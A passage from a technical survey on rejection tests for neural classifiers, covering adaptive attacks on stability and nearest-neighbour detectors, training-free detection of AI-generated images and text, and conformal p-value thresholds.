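The objection arguably applies mainly to embeddings learned only from the known classes. The two-stage test in the 2025 study used a network pretrained on much more varied images and detected images from other domains almost perfectly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* accepts that broad pretraining generally helps, but this does not answer the objection for unseen classes within a domain, where the two-stage test reached only 0.76.

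Another reply is that a distance test does not have to find every kind of error. A designer could use distance to detect unfamiliar inputs and scores based on class probabilities to catch ordinary mistakes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that those scores were best at catching such mistakes.

A designer can test directly whether distance predicts wrong answers in a particular system. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) describes a way to do this for programs that look for security flaws in software. The method sorts test inputs into ten equal groups by their average distance from the k nearest training points, then compares the groups' error rates. If errors become more common as distance increases, rejecting the farthest inputs will remove a disproportionate share of the mistakes. If the error rate is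 the same in every group, rejecting those inputs won't make the remaining answers more reliable.

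## What happens when an attacker knows the test

Most of the detection rates in the earlier sections come from attacks aimed only at the classifier. Such an attack searches for any altered input that gets a wrong label, without trying to avoid the rejection test. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* that it may therefore end up in the regions the test rejects. An attacker who knows the test can avoid those regions, so a high detection rate against an unaware attacker is weak evidence of security.

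### What an adaptive attack has to achieve

An adaptive attack must find an input that the classifier gets wrong and the rejection test accepts, so the relevant measure is the share of attacks that achieve both. Suppose 980 of 1,000 attacks change the label and the test catches 90% of those, so 98 succeed. After the attacker adapts, the test catches only 20%, but only 100 attacks still change the label, so 80 succeed. The system is slightly safer even though the detection rate fell from 90% to 20%.

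*Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that the changes stay within the permitted size, and reporting how often the attack succeeds. Otherwise, a weak attack can make a detector look strong. Some detectors respond so abruptly or so flatly to small changes that they give an attack no direction to search in. The search then stalls, even though harmful inputs exist.

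Sotgiu and colleagues describe a useful way to check an attack by increasing the permitted change until the defence fails. With no limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with a genuine photograph of a dog, which the test ought to accept. If a defence still seems to hold at very large changes, the attack's search was probably inadequate.

Some detector papers now include adaptive attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026) includes in its final evaluation four attacks that take the detector into account, and *USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to both the classifier and the detector.

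### Attacking a stability test

Kalita and Singh ran an adaptive attack on four of their 14 CIFAR-10 networks. The attack searched for a wrong label, with a penalty for any change in the label or the confidence under the six mild changes. The attacker knew which changes the test used, but not the random noise it would draw. The table shows the results for three weights on the penalty. With a weight of 0, the attack makes no attempt to pass the test. Both AUROCs are for the consistency score.

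| Budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the prediction | AUROC, clean against attacked images | AUROC, right against wrong labels on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 |

At a budget of 4/255, the heaviest penalty reduced the detection AUROC from 0.81 to 0.09, because the attacked images became more stable than clean ones. It also made the attack less effective, with 6% of attacks changing the prediction, down from 98%. Kalita and Singh conclude that, with this attack, an attacker can fool the network or keep the image stable, but rarely both.

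The 0.09 is less alarming than it looks because it comes from comparing clean images with all the attacked ones, 94% of which kept their original prediction. Among the attacked images, those with wrong labels were still less stable than those with right labels in 86% of pairs.

The middle weight is more worrying because, at 8/255, 86% of the attacks changed the prediction, while the detection AUROC was only 0.67. Kalita and Singh report these figures separately, so the share of attacks that both changed the prediction and would have passed a threshold is unknown, but it could be large.

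The trade-off may also come partly from the design of the attack. Clean images are usually stable already, and images near a decision boundary are not, so a heavy penalty makes the attack less likely to cross the boundary. Kalita and Singh tried one form of attack, with 20 steps. They say that stronger or differently weighted attacks might avoid the trade-off, and they do not claim that the test is secure.

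### Attacking a distance test

A network computes its logits from the embedding in its last inner layer, and training tends to give each class its own region there. To produce a confident wrong label, an attack has to move the embedding towards the region of the wrong class. If the embedding moves far enough, its nearest neighbours are training points of that class, and the k-NN distance is small.

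Sotgiu and colleagues observed this as they increased the size of the attack. Small changes left the embeddings in the empty space between classes, so the rejection rate rose at first. Larger changes moved the embeddings among another class's training points, where the test could no longer distinguish them.

An attacker can also target the distance. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested this with an attack that alters an image beyond recognition without changing the classifier's label. A rejection test should reject such images. In a small pilot, five people could name only 8% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images, but the network gave them all their original labels with almost complete confidence.

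Mahalanobis distance, at a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images, detected every adversarial image when the attack was not designed to evade it. When the attack also kept the distance small, detection fell to 0%, and at least 99% of the attacks still succeeded with changes of the same size. These images also evaded a second detector fitted to different data, so the attacker did not need to know the detector's exact parameters.

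A k-NN test based on the angle between embeddings never flagged the standard version of these images, even though that version was not designed to evade rejection tests. This may be because the attack mostly made the embeddings longer, and a test that compares only directions cannot detect a change in length.

Borji also tried a range of weights on the distance. At a weight of 1, the attack evaded detection but succeeded only 11% of the time, which looks like the trade-off in Kalita and Singh's experiment. At weights from 0.001 to 0.02, it evaded detection and almost always succeeded. The two studies use different scales for their weights, and keeping a label is easier than changing it. Still, Kalita and Singh's three weights may have missed a setting that achieves both goals.

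### Checking several layers

*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) describes a handwritten 6 that an attack caused the network to label as a 5. Almost all its neighbours in the last layer were 5s, but its neighbours in the first layer were generally still 6s.

Deep Neural Rejection (DNR), the method of Sotgiu and colleagues, uses this difference by checking three layers. At each layer, it trains a classifier that compares the embedding $z$ with stored training points $z_i$ through terms of the form

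$$e^{-\gamma \lVert z - z_i \rVert^2}$$

These terms shrink towards zero as the embedding moves away from the stored points. If $\gamma$ is 0.001, a point at a distance of 10 contributes 0.90, and a point at 100 contributes 0.00005. Another classifier of the same kind combines the scores from the three layers, and DNR rejects the input if no class scores above a threshold.

Sotgiu and colleagues tested DNR on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with an attack that raised the score of a wrong class while avoiding rejection. They set the threshold to reject 10% of clean images, twice the usual rate. DNR withstood larger changes than the unprotected network but was only slightly better than a version that checked the last layer alone. Both versions failed once the changes were large enough.

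Even this modest advantage may be overstated. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports that attacks on DNR often stalled inside the rejection region, where the exponential terms are almost flat and give the search little direction. Crecchi and colleagues therefore ran the attack on a smoother stand-in for DNR, and DNR still did better than the unprotected network.

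Checking several layers also takes more computation. On CIFAR-10, DNR compared each input with about 25,000 stored points. Crecchi and colleagues reduced this to about 1,000 with similar resistance to attack, although accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 89.2%.

### Later attacks on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

DkNN, which checks the labels of an input's neighbours at every layer, seemed to do well at first. Papernot and McDaniel reported that it was robust to an adaptive attack that made an input's embedding resemble that of a training point from another class.

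Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN for handwritten digits and attacked it more directly. The earlier attack tried to match a single training image in the first layer, but an attacker only needs enough neighbours across the layers to have the wrong label, so the new attack aimed for that. When each pixel could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the earlier attack reduced accuracy from 98.8% to 88.9%, and the new one to 17.4%. At a limit of 0.3, accuracy fell to zero.

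These are large changes, more than six times the 8/255 that Kalita and Singh allowed on photographs. Some attacks that limited the total change instead of the change per pixel also altered which digit the image seemed to show. For example, some attacked 4s had closed tops, so a person might read them as 9s.

Credibility, DkNN's measure of support from the training data, caught many of the attacks but not enough. Rejecting answers with a credibility below 10% let through 28% of the adversarial examples at a limit of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3, and reduced accuracy on clean digits to 91.2%. At the 0.2 limit, about 83% of attacked digits got a wrong label, so roughly 23% of all attacked digits were both mislabelled and accepted.

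The attack was not designed to raise credibility, so one that was would probably get through more often. Sitawarin and Wagner still consider credibility a more robust way to detect attacks than softmax confidence.

*ASK* (2021) extended the attacks to photographs. Its attack on a CIFAR-10 version of DkNN reduced accuracy more than two earlier attacks, even though the underlying network was adversarially trained.

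### How robustness depends on k

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies a classifier that gives each input the most common label among its $k$ nearest training points. Robustness at an input is measured by the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently.

If $k$ stays fixed, this distance shrinks to zero as the training set grows, wherever the two classes overlap. Suppose 10% of the inputs in some region are dogs and the rest are cats. With $k = 1$, an attacker only has to move a cat next to the nearest dog, which gets closer as training data is added. With a larger fixed $k$, the attacker has to find a small cluster made up mostly of dogs, but such clusters also become more common as data is added. The classifier can still be accurate on average in such a region. Where the classes do not overlap,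 a fixed $k$ can be robust.

More data helps if $k$ grows quickly enough with it. For $n$ training points with $d$ numbers each, Wang and colleagues proved that the classifier becomes as robust as the best possible one if $k$ is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{d\,n \log n}$$

For the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, with 784 pixels each, this is about 23,000 before any constant factor. There are only about 6,000 examples of each digit, so most of the neighbours would have the wrong label. Wang and colleagues call such values too high for practical use and propose using $k = 1$ after removing training points that lie too close to points of another class. On three datasets, this roughly matched or outperformed both the ordinary 1-nearest-neighbour classifier and one with adversarial training.

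The theory applies to votes among labels, whereas the distance to the k-th neighbour changes by no more than the input moves. If the threshold is 0.30 and an unknown input has a distance of 1.29, an attacker must move it by at least 0.99 to get it accepted, whatever $k$ is. This would be strong protection if the test measured distances between the images themselves, but when it measures distances between embeddings, a tiny change to the pixels may move the embedding that far.

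Sitawarin and Wagner's results fit this explanation. Successful attacks on a nearest-neighbour classifier that compared pixels needed an average change of 6.6, while those on DkNN needed only 2.2. A k-NN test can therefore be only as secure as the network that supplies its embeddings. *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025) reports that its k-NN test on extracted features strongly resists attacks. If so, that resistance probably comes more from the features than from the distance formula.

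### Making valid inputs look unknown

An attacker may instead want the system to reject inputs it should accept. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a stop sign that a car's rejection test discards, so the car does not stop. In other systems, many false rejections could overwhelm the people who review them. This attack is easier in one respect, because it does not have to produce a wrong label. To trigger a rejection, the attacker could move a valid input close to a decision boundary if the system uses a stability test, or move the input's embedding away from the training points if it uses a distance test.

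Chen and colleagues attacked known images to get them rejected and unknown images to get them accepted, changing each colour value by at most 1/255. The table gives FPR95 averaged over six sets of unknown images. Outlier exposure trains the network to give all classes nearly equal probability for each image in a collection of unrelated images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
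|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.7% | 100.0% | 81.7% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31.0% | 89.8% | 53.8% | 95.8% |
| Outlier exposure with ODIN | 4.2% | 99.0% | 47.6% | 99.5% |
| ALOE with ODIN | 4.5% | 41.6% | 58.5% | 88.5% |

Outlier exposure with ODIN performed best of the existing methods when there was no attack, but under attack it accepted almost every unknown image. The experiment attacked both known and unknown images, so the figures do not show how much damage each kind of attack did alone. The experiment did not include k-NN distance.

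Chen and colleagues' remedy, ALOE, trains the network on attacked versions of both known and unrelated images. It worked almost perfectly on traffic signs, where FPR95 under attack was 0.7%, but only partly on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on CIFAR-100. *RODEO* (2025), another method that trains for robustness, also gave only partial protection. With one CIFAR-10 class at a time treated as known, its average AUROC fell from 0.87 on clean images to about 0.70 under strong attacks.

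Resisting these attacks can conflict with catching ordinary adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues argue that a known image with an invisible change is still a known image, so a test for unknown inputs should accept it. At a threshold that rejected 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, none of their tests rejected more than 13% of images altered by 1/255 to fool the classifier. Accepting the altered images is correct if the test is only meant to detect unknown inputs, but it lets the classifier's wrong answers through.

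## Using the two tests to detect AI-generated images and text

Both tests may accept an AI-generated image of a cat. The classifier's label, "cat", is correct and may stay the same under every small change to the image, and the embedding may lie among those of real cats. Detecting the fake means determining whether a camera took the picture. The evidence is often in fine texture and noise, and training a network to name objects does little to preserve those details in its embeddings.

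Researchers have therefore adapted both tests to ignore the class label and use embeddings from large networks pretrained on varied images, usually DINOv2 or CLIP (a network that learned to match images with captions). A perturbation test measures how far the embedding moves when the image changes slightly, and a k-NN test measures how close the embedding is to those of stored images. In this section, AUROC is the chance that a random generated image gets a more suspicious score than a random real one.

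### RIGID

He, Chen and Ho (2024), in *RIGID*, proposed a noise test that needs no training and no examples of generated images:

1. Compute the image's embedding with DINOv2.
2. Add faint random noise to a copy of the image.
3. Compute the copy's embedding with the same network.
4. Measure the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is the cosine of the angle between them and equals 1 if they point in the same direction.
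5. Label the image as generated if the similarity is at or below a threshold.

In symbols, the test labels an image $x$ as generated if

$$\mathrm{sim}\left(f(x),\, f(x + \lambda\delta)\right) \le \epsilon$$

where $f$ computes the embedding, $\delta$ is Gaussian noise, $\lambda$ is the strength of the noise and $\epsilon$ is the threshold. The designer chooses $\epsilon$ so that most real images pass, for example 95%. Suppose the noise turns the embedding of a real photograph by 19 degrees and that of a generated one by 36 degrees. The similarities are 0.95 and 0.81, so a threshold of 0.90 separates the two.

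RIGID assumes that noise moves the embeddings of real images less than those of generated images. *Understanding and Improving Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detections with Vision Foundation Models* (2024) attributes this to the network's training on a vast number of real photographs, which makes the embeddings of real images stable but may not do the same for generated ones. He and colleagues derive a link between RIGID's score and how steeply the similarity changes around an image. But their only evidence that it changes more steeply around generated images is a plot, so the assumption has been observed but not proved.

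On nine generators that imitate ImageNet photographs, RIGID had an average AUROC of 0.87, with scores from 0.72 for DiT to 0.94 for BigGAN. On seven generators of bedroom pictures, its average was 0.88. He and colleagues acknowledge that such tests struggle with high-quality images like those from DiT. They also found that RIGID worked well over a range of noise levels.

### WaRPAD

*Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (Choi, Lee and Lee, 2025) keeps RIGID's assumption but replaces the random noise with a change to the image's fine detail. Its test, WaRPAD, uses a Haar wavelet to separate an image into local averages and the differences between neighbouring pixels, then shrinks the differences by 10%. For example, two neighbouring pixels with brightness values of 100 and 120 become 101 and 119. Their average stays at 110, but their difference falls from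 20 to 18.

This change suits DINOv2 because the network was trained to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same photograph, resized to a standard size. Cropping and resizing alter the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the network should have learned to tolerate such changes in real photographs.

WaRPAD also enlarges the image, cuts it into 16 or 36 square patches, applies the test to each patch and averages the similarities. On Synthbuster, a benchmark with nine generators, the new perturbation and the patches together gave an AUROC of 0.83, while either alone gave at most 0.66 and RIGID gave 0.59. WaRPAD also beat RIGID on GenImage, a benchmark with eight generators (0.95 against 0.82), and on bedroom pictures (0.93 against 0.86).

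Despite these averages, both tests failed on DALL-E 3, where WaRPAD scored 0.42 and RIGID 0.44. The DALL-E 3 images tended to be steadier than the real ones, contrary to the tests' assumption. WaRPAD is also sensitive to the choice of wavelet. On Synthbuster, it scored between 0.45 and 0.54 with each of the nine wavelets that produce more structured changes, because they disturbed the embeddings of real photographs too. Choi and colleagues expect the test to become less effective as generators learn to reproduce fine detail accurately.

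### Comparing distances to real and generated images

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) introduced the best-known nearest-neighbour method in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, after finding that ordinary training failed on unfamiliar kinds of generator. A network trained to tell real photographs from the output of ProGAN, an early generator, recognised 99% of real photographs but identified fewer than 5% of the images from three generators of other kinds as fake. It had learned to look for ProGAN's traces and labelled everything else as real.

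Ojha and colleagues instead used CLIP embeddings, which nobody had trained for this task. They stored the embeddings of 360,000 real photographs and 360,000 ProGAN images. Their rule labels a new image $x$ as generated if its nearest stored generated image is closer than its nearest stored real one:

$$\min_i d\left(\phi(x), \phi(f_i)\right) < \min_i d\left(\phi(x), \phi(r_i)\right)$$

Here $\phi$ computes the embedding, $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the stored generated and real images, and $d$ is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

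Comparing an image's distances to real and generated images differs from measuring its distance to real images alone, which depends mostly on what the image shows. Suppose a generated picture of a cat is 0.20 from the nearest real image and 0.17 from the nearest generated one, while a genuine photograph of a rare deep-sea fish is 0.45 from the nearest real image and 0.50 from the nearest generated one. A test that rejects anything more than 0.30 from the real images accepts the generated cat and rejects the genuine fish. Comparing the two distances classifies both correctly. The cat is closer to a generated image, and the fish is closer to a real one even though its unusual subject puts it far from both collections.

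A k-NN test for unknown inputs estimates only how common known inputs are near a point. Storing generated images as well lets the test estimate how common generated images are near that point, but only for generators similar to the one that produced the stored images.

With ProGAN as the only source of generated images, the nearest-neighbour method had an average accuracy of 82% to 84% on 19 test sets, depending on the number of neighbours. The best version of the conventionally trained network reached 70%. On generators from families new to both methods, the nearest-neighbour method was about 25 to 30 percentage points more accurate. A simple linear classifier on the same embeddings did about as well overall, at 81%, without searching through stored images.

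Those results are now mainly of historical interest. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) tested the detector, probably in its linear form, on Synthbuster. It still recognised 93.5% of real photographs as real, but only 10.4% of Midjourney 5 images and 0.7% of DALL-E 3 images as fake. Like the network it was meant to improve on, it classified newer generated images as real. In *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), the detector averages 15.4 out of 100 on five newer generators, while the best of the older detectors in the same comparison averages 94.4.

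### The 2026 audit

Results for these tests are hard to compare because researchers use different images, sizes and file formats. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) therefore runs several tests under the same conditions, using 800 real ImageNet photographs and 100 images from each of seven generators in GenImage.

Their noise test followed RIGID, using the base-sized DINOv2 and averaging the similarity over three random noise draws. Their k-NN test used the same network and measured the average distance from an image to its five nearest neighbours among 1,000 other real photographs. The table gives the AUROC for each generator. The noise levels are standard deviations on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so 0.05 is about 13 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

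| Generator | Noise test, 0.01 | Noise test, 0.05 | Noise test, 0.3 | Distance to real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| BigGAN | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| GLIDE | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Midjourney | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| VQDM | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Wukong | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
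| All seven | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

#### How the noise level reverses the test

At a noise level of 0.05, the noise test scored 0.93 on BigGAN but 0.41 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The average similarity was 0.947 for real photographs, 0.811 for BigGAN images and 0.957 for Stable Diffusion images. The Stable Diffusion images were on average more stable than the real photographs, so the test ranked them as less likely to be fake.

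With the noise reduced to 0.01, the AUROC was above 0.5 for all seven generators, as the test predicts, but it was only 0.53 for Stable Diffusion. With 100 generated and 800 real images, random scores would give an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.56 about 95% of the time. The 0.53 falls within that range, so it is no evidence that the test works on Stable Diffusion. The 0.41 falls below it and is unlikely to be due to chance.

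At 0.3, the direction reversed for six of the seven generators. The average similarity fell to 0.39 for real photographs but only to 0.65 for Stable Diffusion images. Reversing the rule at this level, so that steadier images are treated as generated, would give an AUROC of 0.85 for Stable Diffusion but only 0.45 for ADM. Choosing the right rule therefore requires knowing which generator made the image.

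Zhou and Wang ruled out several simpler explanations. A sign error in their program would have reversed the scores for all seven generators, not just two. A second run with fresh noise gave nearly the same scores. GenImage stores real photographs as JPEG files and generated images as PNG files, so a test might respond to compression traces. But when Zhou and Wang re-saved every image as a JPEG of the same quality, the noise test still scored 0.90 on BigGAN and 0.40 on Stable Diffusion.

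They suggest that the cause is how the generators work. Stable Diffusion and Wukong produce a compressed description of an image and then decode it into pixels, which leaves the result locally smooth. ADM, BigGAN and VQDM tend to leave stronger artefacts in the fine detail, and noise may disrupt these artefacts more easily. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

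At a noise level of 0.01, taking embeddings from a middle layer of DINOv2 raised the AUROC for Stable Diffusion from 0.53 to 0.62 but lowered it for VQDM from 0.84 to 0.57.

#### Distance to real images alone

The k-NN test scored 0.57 overall, only slightly better than guessing. DINOv2 embeddings mainly describe what an image shows, so the embedding of a convincing generated dog lies close to those of real dogs. The audit stored no generated images for comparison, so the 0.57 does not measure how well Ojha and colleagues' method would have done.

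#### Other settings and limits

The audit also covered a test that compresses and rebuilds an image, on the assumption that generated images are rebuilt more accurately. Its AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.83 when Zhou and Wang changed only the network that compares the original with the rebuilt image. With the better network, AUROC on BigGAN fell from 0.91 to 0.53 when they cropped images at their original size instead of resizing them first. Averaging this test with the noise test gave an AUROC of 0.829, below the 0.835 of the rebuilding test alone, because for two generators the noise test rated real images as more likely to be fake than generated ones.

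The audit is small, and its GenImage data dates from 2023, so it covers no newer generators. It used one embedding network and one k-NN setting, and varied the noise level only on images without added compression. It shows that the direction of a noise test can reverse, but not how often this happens with other networks or current generators.

### Better embeddings for nearest neighbours

A k-NN test can do much better if its embeddings capture how an image was made. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution*, Álvarez Urueña, Huertas Tato and Camacho (2025) used contrastive training to teach a network to group images by their source. They stored 150 labelled images per class, including some from generators that the network had not seen in training, and classified new images by their nearest neighbours, with an average accuracy of 91.3%.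 A designer can add a new generator without retraining the network, but first has to know that it exists and collect images from it.

*Beyond Known Fakes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for such images by using one known generator. The researchers train a detector on real photographs and that generator's output, then store the embeddings of 3,000 of the generated images. If a new image resembles these, the method labels it as generated. Otherwise, it passes the image through the known generator to make a new version and measures the k-NN distance from that version to the stored embeddings.

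At this stage, a short distance means the original was real. The new version of a real photograph carries only the known generator's traces, so it resembles the stored images. If the original came from another generator, its new version carries traces of both generators and is farther from the stored images. The threshold accepts 95% of the new versions made from real photographs.

Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 96.7% on 16 generators. They assume that an attacker cannot query the detector repeatedly or access the regeneration step, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the detector withstands adaptive attacks. Each new image that passes the first check must also go through a generator, which takes more computation than a single embedding.

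Comparing an image only with real ones can also work better than it did in the audit. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) compares each image with the average embedding of the real images used in pretraining, and labels it real if the similarity is above 0.85. This gave an accuracy of 86.3% without any examples of generated images. But the researchers chose the threshold by hand, so a threshold fixed in advance might do worse.

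### Tests on newer generators

*Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (Sonoda and Srinivasan, 2026) tested RIGID and WaRPAD on OpenFake, a collection of images from 34 generators, many of them commercial. The table compares the AUROC of RIGID and WaRPAD with that of a new test the paper proposes.

| Generator | RIGID | WaRPAD | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-image-1 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
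| Imagen 4 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Midjourney 7 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Grok-2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Average of 34 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

On average, RIGID was barely better than guessing, and its AUROC was below 0.5 for 14 of the 34 generators. WaRPAD did somewhat better, but in 70% of pairs it ranked the Grok-2 image as less suspicious than the real one.

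The new test reverses RIGID's assumption. It adds noise only to the fine detail, takes embeddings from a middle layer of CLIP, and treats images whose embeddings change less as generated. Sonoda and Srinivasan reason that real photographs contain more varied fine detail, so disturbing it changes them more. The AUROC of 0.88 may be somewhat optimistic, because they also used OpenFake to study how the layer and the noise strength affect the result. The test also depends heavily on the network. Its AUROC was 0.68 with DINOv2 and 0.50 with the newer DINOv3.

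*Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same middle layer of CLIP but keeps the original assumption that the representations of real images move less. It perturbs each image with a blur like that of an unfocused lens. On images from 4,803 generators, the blur test had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.64 for RIGID and 0.67 for the linear version of Ojha and colleagues' detector. Replacing the blur with Gaussian noise reduced the test's AUROC to 0.72. The method needs some labelled examples, because Huang and colleagues chose the layer that best separated real from generated images in GenImage's training data.

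Both of these tests did well on GenImage, with AUROCs of 0.97 for the fine-detail noise and 0.93 for the blur, although one classifies steadier images as generated and the other as real. Whether real or generated images move more therefore seems to depend on the perturbation as well as on the generator. A designer who changes the perturbation has to check again which kind moves more, using images from each generator that matters.

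RIGID's results vary between studies even on the same generator. For the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images in GenImage, its AUROC was 0.60 in Sonoda and Srinivasan's comparison, 0.65 in Huang and colleagues' and 0.68 in Choi and colleagues'. The audit's version scored between 0.15 and 0.53. Differences in noise level, network size and image preparation could all contribute.

#### Processed images and matched content

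Most images online have been compressed, resized or edited, which can remove a generator's traces or add misleading ones. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 42 generators and 35 kinds of processing, including compression by neural networks and invisible watermarks. On the hardest processed images, the best existing detector, excluding general vision-language models, had an AUROC of 0.55, and the best detector trained on the benchmark's own data reached 0.75. Even mild processing made detectors much less accurate, largely because they began to label real photographs as generated.

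Gushchin and colleagues also used k-NN distances to choose difficult images. They estimated how densely real and generated images lie around each image, using features that describe its content, quality and structure, and kept images where the two densities differed by at most a factor of about 1.65. A k-NN comparison in that feature space would barely distinguish the real images in this set from the generated ones. Yet the average AUROC of existing detectors fell only from 0.826 to 0.809, which suggests that the detectors relied mostly on traces that those features do not capture. Restricting the set to the hardest generators lowered the average much more, to 0.723.

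### DetectGPT and generated text

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied a perturbation test to text in *DetectGPT*. A language model assigns a probability to any passage, and text that the model wrote itself tends to sit near a local peak, where most small rewordings are less probable. Human writing shows this pattern less strongly. DetectGPT masks short spans of the passage $x$, has a second model fill the gaps to make $n$ reworded copies $\tilde{x}_i$, and computes the average drop in log-probability:

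$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

If a passage has a log-probability of −210 and its copies average −225, the drop of 15 suggests that the model wrote it. A drop of 3, from −240 to −243, would suggest a human author. On fake news articles written by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method that needed no training.

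DetectGPT needs probabilities from the model that wrote the text, or from a similar one, and many runs per passage. Fast-DetectGPT (2023) replaced the reworded copies with alternative words sampled from a model's predictions, which made the test about 340 times faster. Commercial models usually reveal only some of their probabilities, so *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates the missing ones. With GPT-3.5 supplying the probabilities, Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of about 0.95 on text from five newer models. That is a good result for unaltered text, but it predates the models of 2026 and does not cover text changed to evade detection. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) showed that paraphrasing could cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70% to 5% with the threshold set to flag 1% of human writing.

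## Setting thresholds and running both tests together

A stability score or k-NN distance that is normal for one network may be extreme for another. Conformal p-values avoid this problem by ranking each new score among the scores of known inputs. Both tests' ranks are on the same scale, so a designer can limit false rejections without knowing how either score is distributed.

### Turning a score into a p-value

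Let $s$ be a score that is higher for more suspicious inputs, such as the k-NN distance or 1 minus the stability score. The designer computes it for a calibration set of $n$ known inputs that the network did not see in training. The p-value of a new input is then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \ge s}{n + 1}$$

Suppose the calibration set has 999 photographs and a new photograph has a k-NN distance of 0.42. If 29 of the 999 have a distance of at least 0.42, the p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03. A rule that rejects inputs with p-values of 0.05 or less would reject the new photograph.

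If the new photograph is a known input, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only the top 50 places lead to rejection, so the chance of a false rejection is 5%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that this guarantee holds for any score. *iDECODe* (2022) applies it to a score based on how a network responds to transformed copies of an input.

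The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition, but training images don't, because the network has learned to fit them and each one is included among its own neighbours. Their k-NN distances tend to be too short, so a threshold based on them would reject too many new known inputs.

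When a test's score can take only a few values, its false rejection rate may be lower than the limit allows. Suppose a stability test makes six altered copies of each input, and 8% of known inputs change label in at least one copy but only 3% do so in two or more. If the limit on false rejections is 5%, the test can reject only inputs that change label in at least two copies, so its false rejection rate is 3%.

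### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee limits false rejections but doesn't show how many unknown inputs the test catches. A rule that rejected 5% of all inputs at random would also satisfy the guarantee. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without knowing something about the unknown inputs in advance.

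The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For 95% of calibration sets with 1,000 inputs, the true rate lies between about 3.7% and 6.4%. With 100 inputs, the range is about 1.6% to 9.9%. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter p-value that keeps the rate within the limit for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but using it sometimes means detecting fewer outliers.

Exchangeability fails if the inputs change after calibration, such as when the system gets a new camera. Even a change in how common each class is can break it. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a single threshold can give very different false rejection rates for different classes. For example, if a test wrongly rejects 8% of cats and 2% of trucks, its overall false rejection rate is 5% when the two are equally common, but 7.4% when nine in ten inputs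 are cats. Separate thresholds for each class, like those in DEM, reduce this problem.

### When unknown inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are unknown. Its test rejects 5% of known inputs and misses 38.5% of unknown ones, the average miss rate that Sun and colleagues reported for k-NN distance on ImageNet with contrastive training. The test rejects 495 of the 9,900 known inputs and about 62 of the 100 unknown ones, so only 11% of its roughly 557 rejections are correct.

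In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is unknown, and the test catches a share $d$ of them and rejects a share $\alpha$ of known inputs, the share of rejections that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

The table applies this formula to the same test with different shares of unknown inputs.

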